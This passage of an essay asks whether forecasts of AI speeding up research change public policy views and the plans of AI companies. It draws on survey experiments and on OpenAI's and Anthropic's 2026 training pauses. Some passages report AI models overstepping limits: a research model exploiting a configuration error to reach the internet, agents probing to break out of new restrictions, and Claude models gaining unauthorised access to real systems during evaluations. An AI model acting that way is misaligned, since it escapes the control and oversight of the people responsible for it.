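*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim that AI would take their jobs within two years. Participants also changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear only slightly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text about an early date doesn't change what people want from government, but much weaker evidence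 about what they would want if they believed the date. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible the forecasts seemed, and a single survey can't show whether people change their minds later.

In a larger experiment, political messages about AI did change policy views. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician about automation and AI. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, a pessimistic version predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points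 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

The two experiments are compatible, since people may respond more to an argument about what a forecast means than to the forecast itself. Menon and Zhang changed the date and left people to work out what it implied for policy. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a politician told people what the effects would be and what he would do about them.

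Battiston and colleagues also measured behaviour. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 per cent signed one on Change.org. Some people who didn't follow through may have disliked leaving the survey or giving their names in public, but most political action takes more effort than signing a petition.

Reading the balanced or the optimistic statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign. The balanced statement therefore increased demand for political intervention but made people less willing to ask for it themselves, which a survey of opinions alone would not have shown.

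Menon and Zhang varied the date, and Battiston and colleagues varied the effects on workers and the economy. Neither experiment told people how much faster research would become. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an experiment on preferences for AI regulation in seven countries, says surprisingly little is known about how people's perceptions of AI's risks shape the regulation they want.

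Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario comes closest to a large research speed-up, but they asked people only once which policies they supported, without telling them to assume any scenario. The study therefore can't show whether rapid progress would change which policies people support, though it does show how they thought it would change the policies' effects. Economists, for example, expected a retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by 0.5 percentage points in general and by 1 point under rapid progress. Some doubted that workers could retrain as quickly as AI was improving.

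Many participants thought rapid progress would eventually make governments more likely to adopt such policies, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. These are forecasts of how governments would respond, so they don't show that the participants would change their own views.

Differences in forecasts also explained little about which policies people supported. Economists and the public made fairly similar economic forecasts, but 57.1 per cent of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7 per cent of economists. The two groups may have different values or different views on how well such a programme would work, and a better forecast of AI progress would not resolve either difference.

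### What moved AI companies in 2026

AI companies know more about the pace of their own research than survey participants do, and in 2026 two of them paused some of that research, mostly after incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face also hit four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

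The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, once its own agents had tried to break out of the new restrictions and it had fixed the flaws they found.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It adds that "rapid progress in our internal research" made stronger safeguards more urgent. This is the closest OpenAI came to citing a research speed-up, but it gave no estimate of one. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused because of the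 rapid progress alone.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a company can respond to a danger before it causes harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of what the model might be able to do. The company already had a written framework that required stronger safeguards for a model at that level of capability, so managers did not have to invent a response. But they decided to slow development less than three weeks after discovering the attack, and the attack may have made them more willing to accept a delay.

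OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations by an outside organisation. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the announcement to repeat its call for the whole industry to pace progress.

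*Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that both companies paused only the parts of their research they couldn't yet trust. It guesses that pausing riskier training hurt Anthropic far more than pausing testing. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so the pause probably favoured safety research over capabilities research for a while. OpenAI also had to divert some computing power to monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much as running the model.

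These pauses are weak evidence of what the companies would do during a large speed-up. A two-week pause gives up four weeks' worth of research at a 2x speed-up but 20 weeks' worth at 10x, and a competitor could gain far more ground at 10x.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Competition played a larger role in Anthropic's decision to weaken a long-standing commitment. According to Axios, the company had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that promise.

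Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. As an example of the first problem, it had supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models increased biological risks. The results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

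This problem would grow with the speed-up. By the end of a six-month trial, the model tested would be a year's worth of research out of date at 2x and five years' worth at 10x. AI would therefore progress further while a company waited for conclusive evidence before pausing.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more emphasis on competition. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he told Time magazine that, with AI advancing so rapidly, it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

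So for Kaplan, rapid progress was a reason not to promise a pause. He was describing AI progress in general, not a forecast of how much AI would speed up research. But a higher forecast could have the same effect, since a company that stopped alone would then expect to fall further behind. A company that raises its forecast from 2x to 10x might become more worried about AI and less willing to pause.

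In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on its own judgement of whether the benefits exceed the risks. He would rather Anthropic admit this openly than quietly break its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the new policy, even at the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap but does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

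Less than six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some of its training. The incidents gave it a specific problem to fix, and it could expect to restart within weeks. The old promise could have required it to stop for as long as it took to control a model, while its competitors carried on. A company might well accept a short pause to fix a specific problem but reject an open-ended one, whatever speed-up it expected.

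All of this relies on the companies' own accounts of their decisions. A company might prefer to blame an incident because it can describe the repairs, or to cite rapid progress because that impresses investors. But the timing supports the explanation that incidents caused most of the pauses, since OpenAI paused twice, each time after a specific failure.

### Who has changed plans because of a new forecast?

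There seems to be no well-documented case of a researcher, funder or forecaster changing plans because they revised their estimate of the research speed-up. The closest example is a decision Anthropic made in April 2026, months before the July incidents came to light. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual ways of monitoring them.

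Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic made this large change of plan because of where it thought AI was heading, but it cited attackers and autonomous agents and did not mention a new estimate of how fast research would go. The effort also overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened.

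In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Although the company was responding to an existing backlog rather than a forecast, the episode is a small example of faster production making checking more valuable.

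Individual examples are even weaker evidence. In an article that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, Ben Casselman of the New York Times reported that economists were beginning to take AI's threat to jobs more seriously, but the article gives no sign that they changed their research plans. Dario Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down since 2023, but mainly because researchers can learn more from current models. The interpretability researcher who lowered an estimate of the safety speed-up did so after the team had already moved to larger models.

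Funders have plenty of published advice on how to spend money if AI arrives early or progress accelerates, but that advice isn't evidence that they followed it. Investors act on their beliefs every day, but it's impossible to tell from bond prices which belief about AI led to a trade.

A funder could collect better evidence fairly easily. It could ask 200 grant applicants how likely they think 2x, 10x and 1,000x speed-ups are, how they plan to divide their time, and what forecast would change that plan. It could then show a random half of them a new measurement of the speed-up, ask everyone the same questions again, and check six months later what they were working on. If an applicant's forecast passed the point where she had said she would switch projects, and she agreed she should switch but didn't, habit or lack of money would be a better explanation than disagreement about AI.
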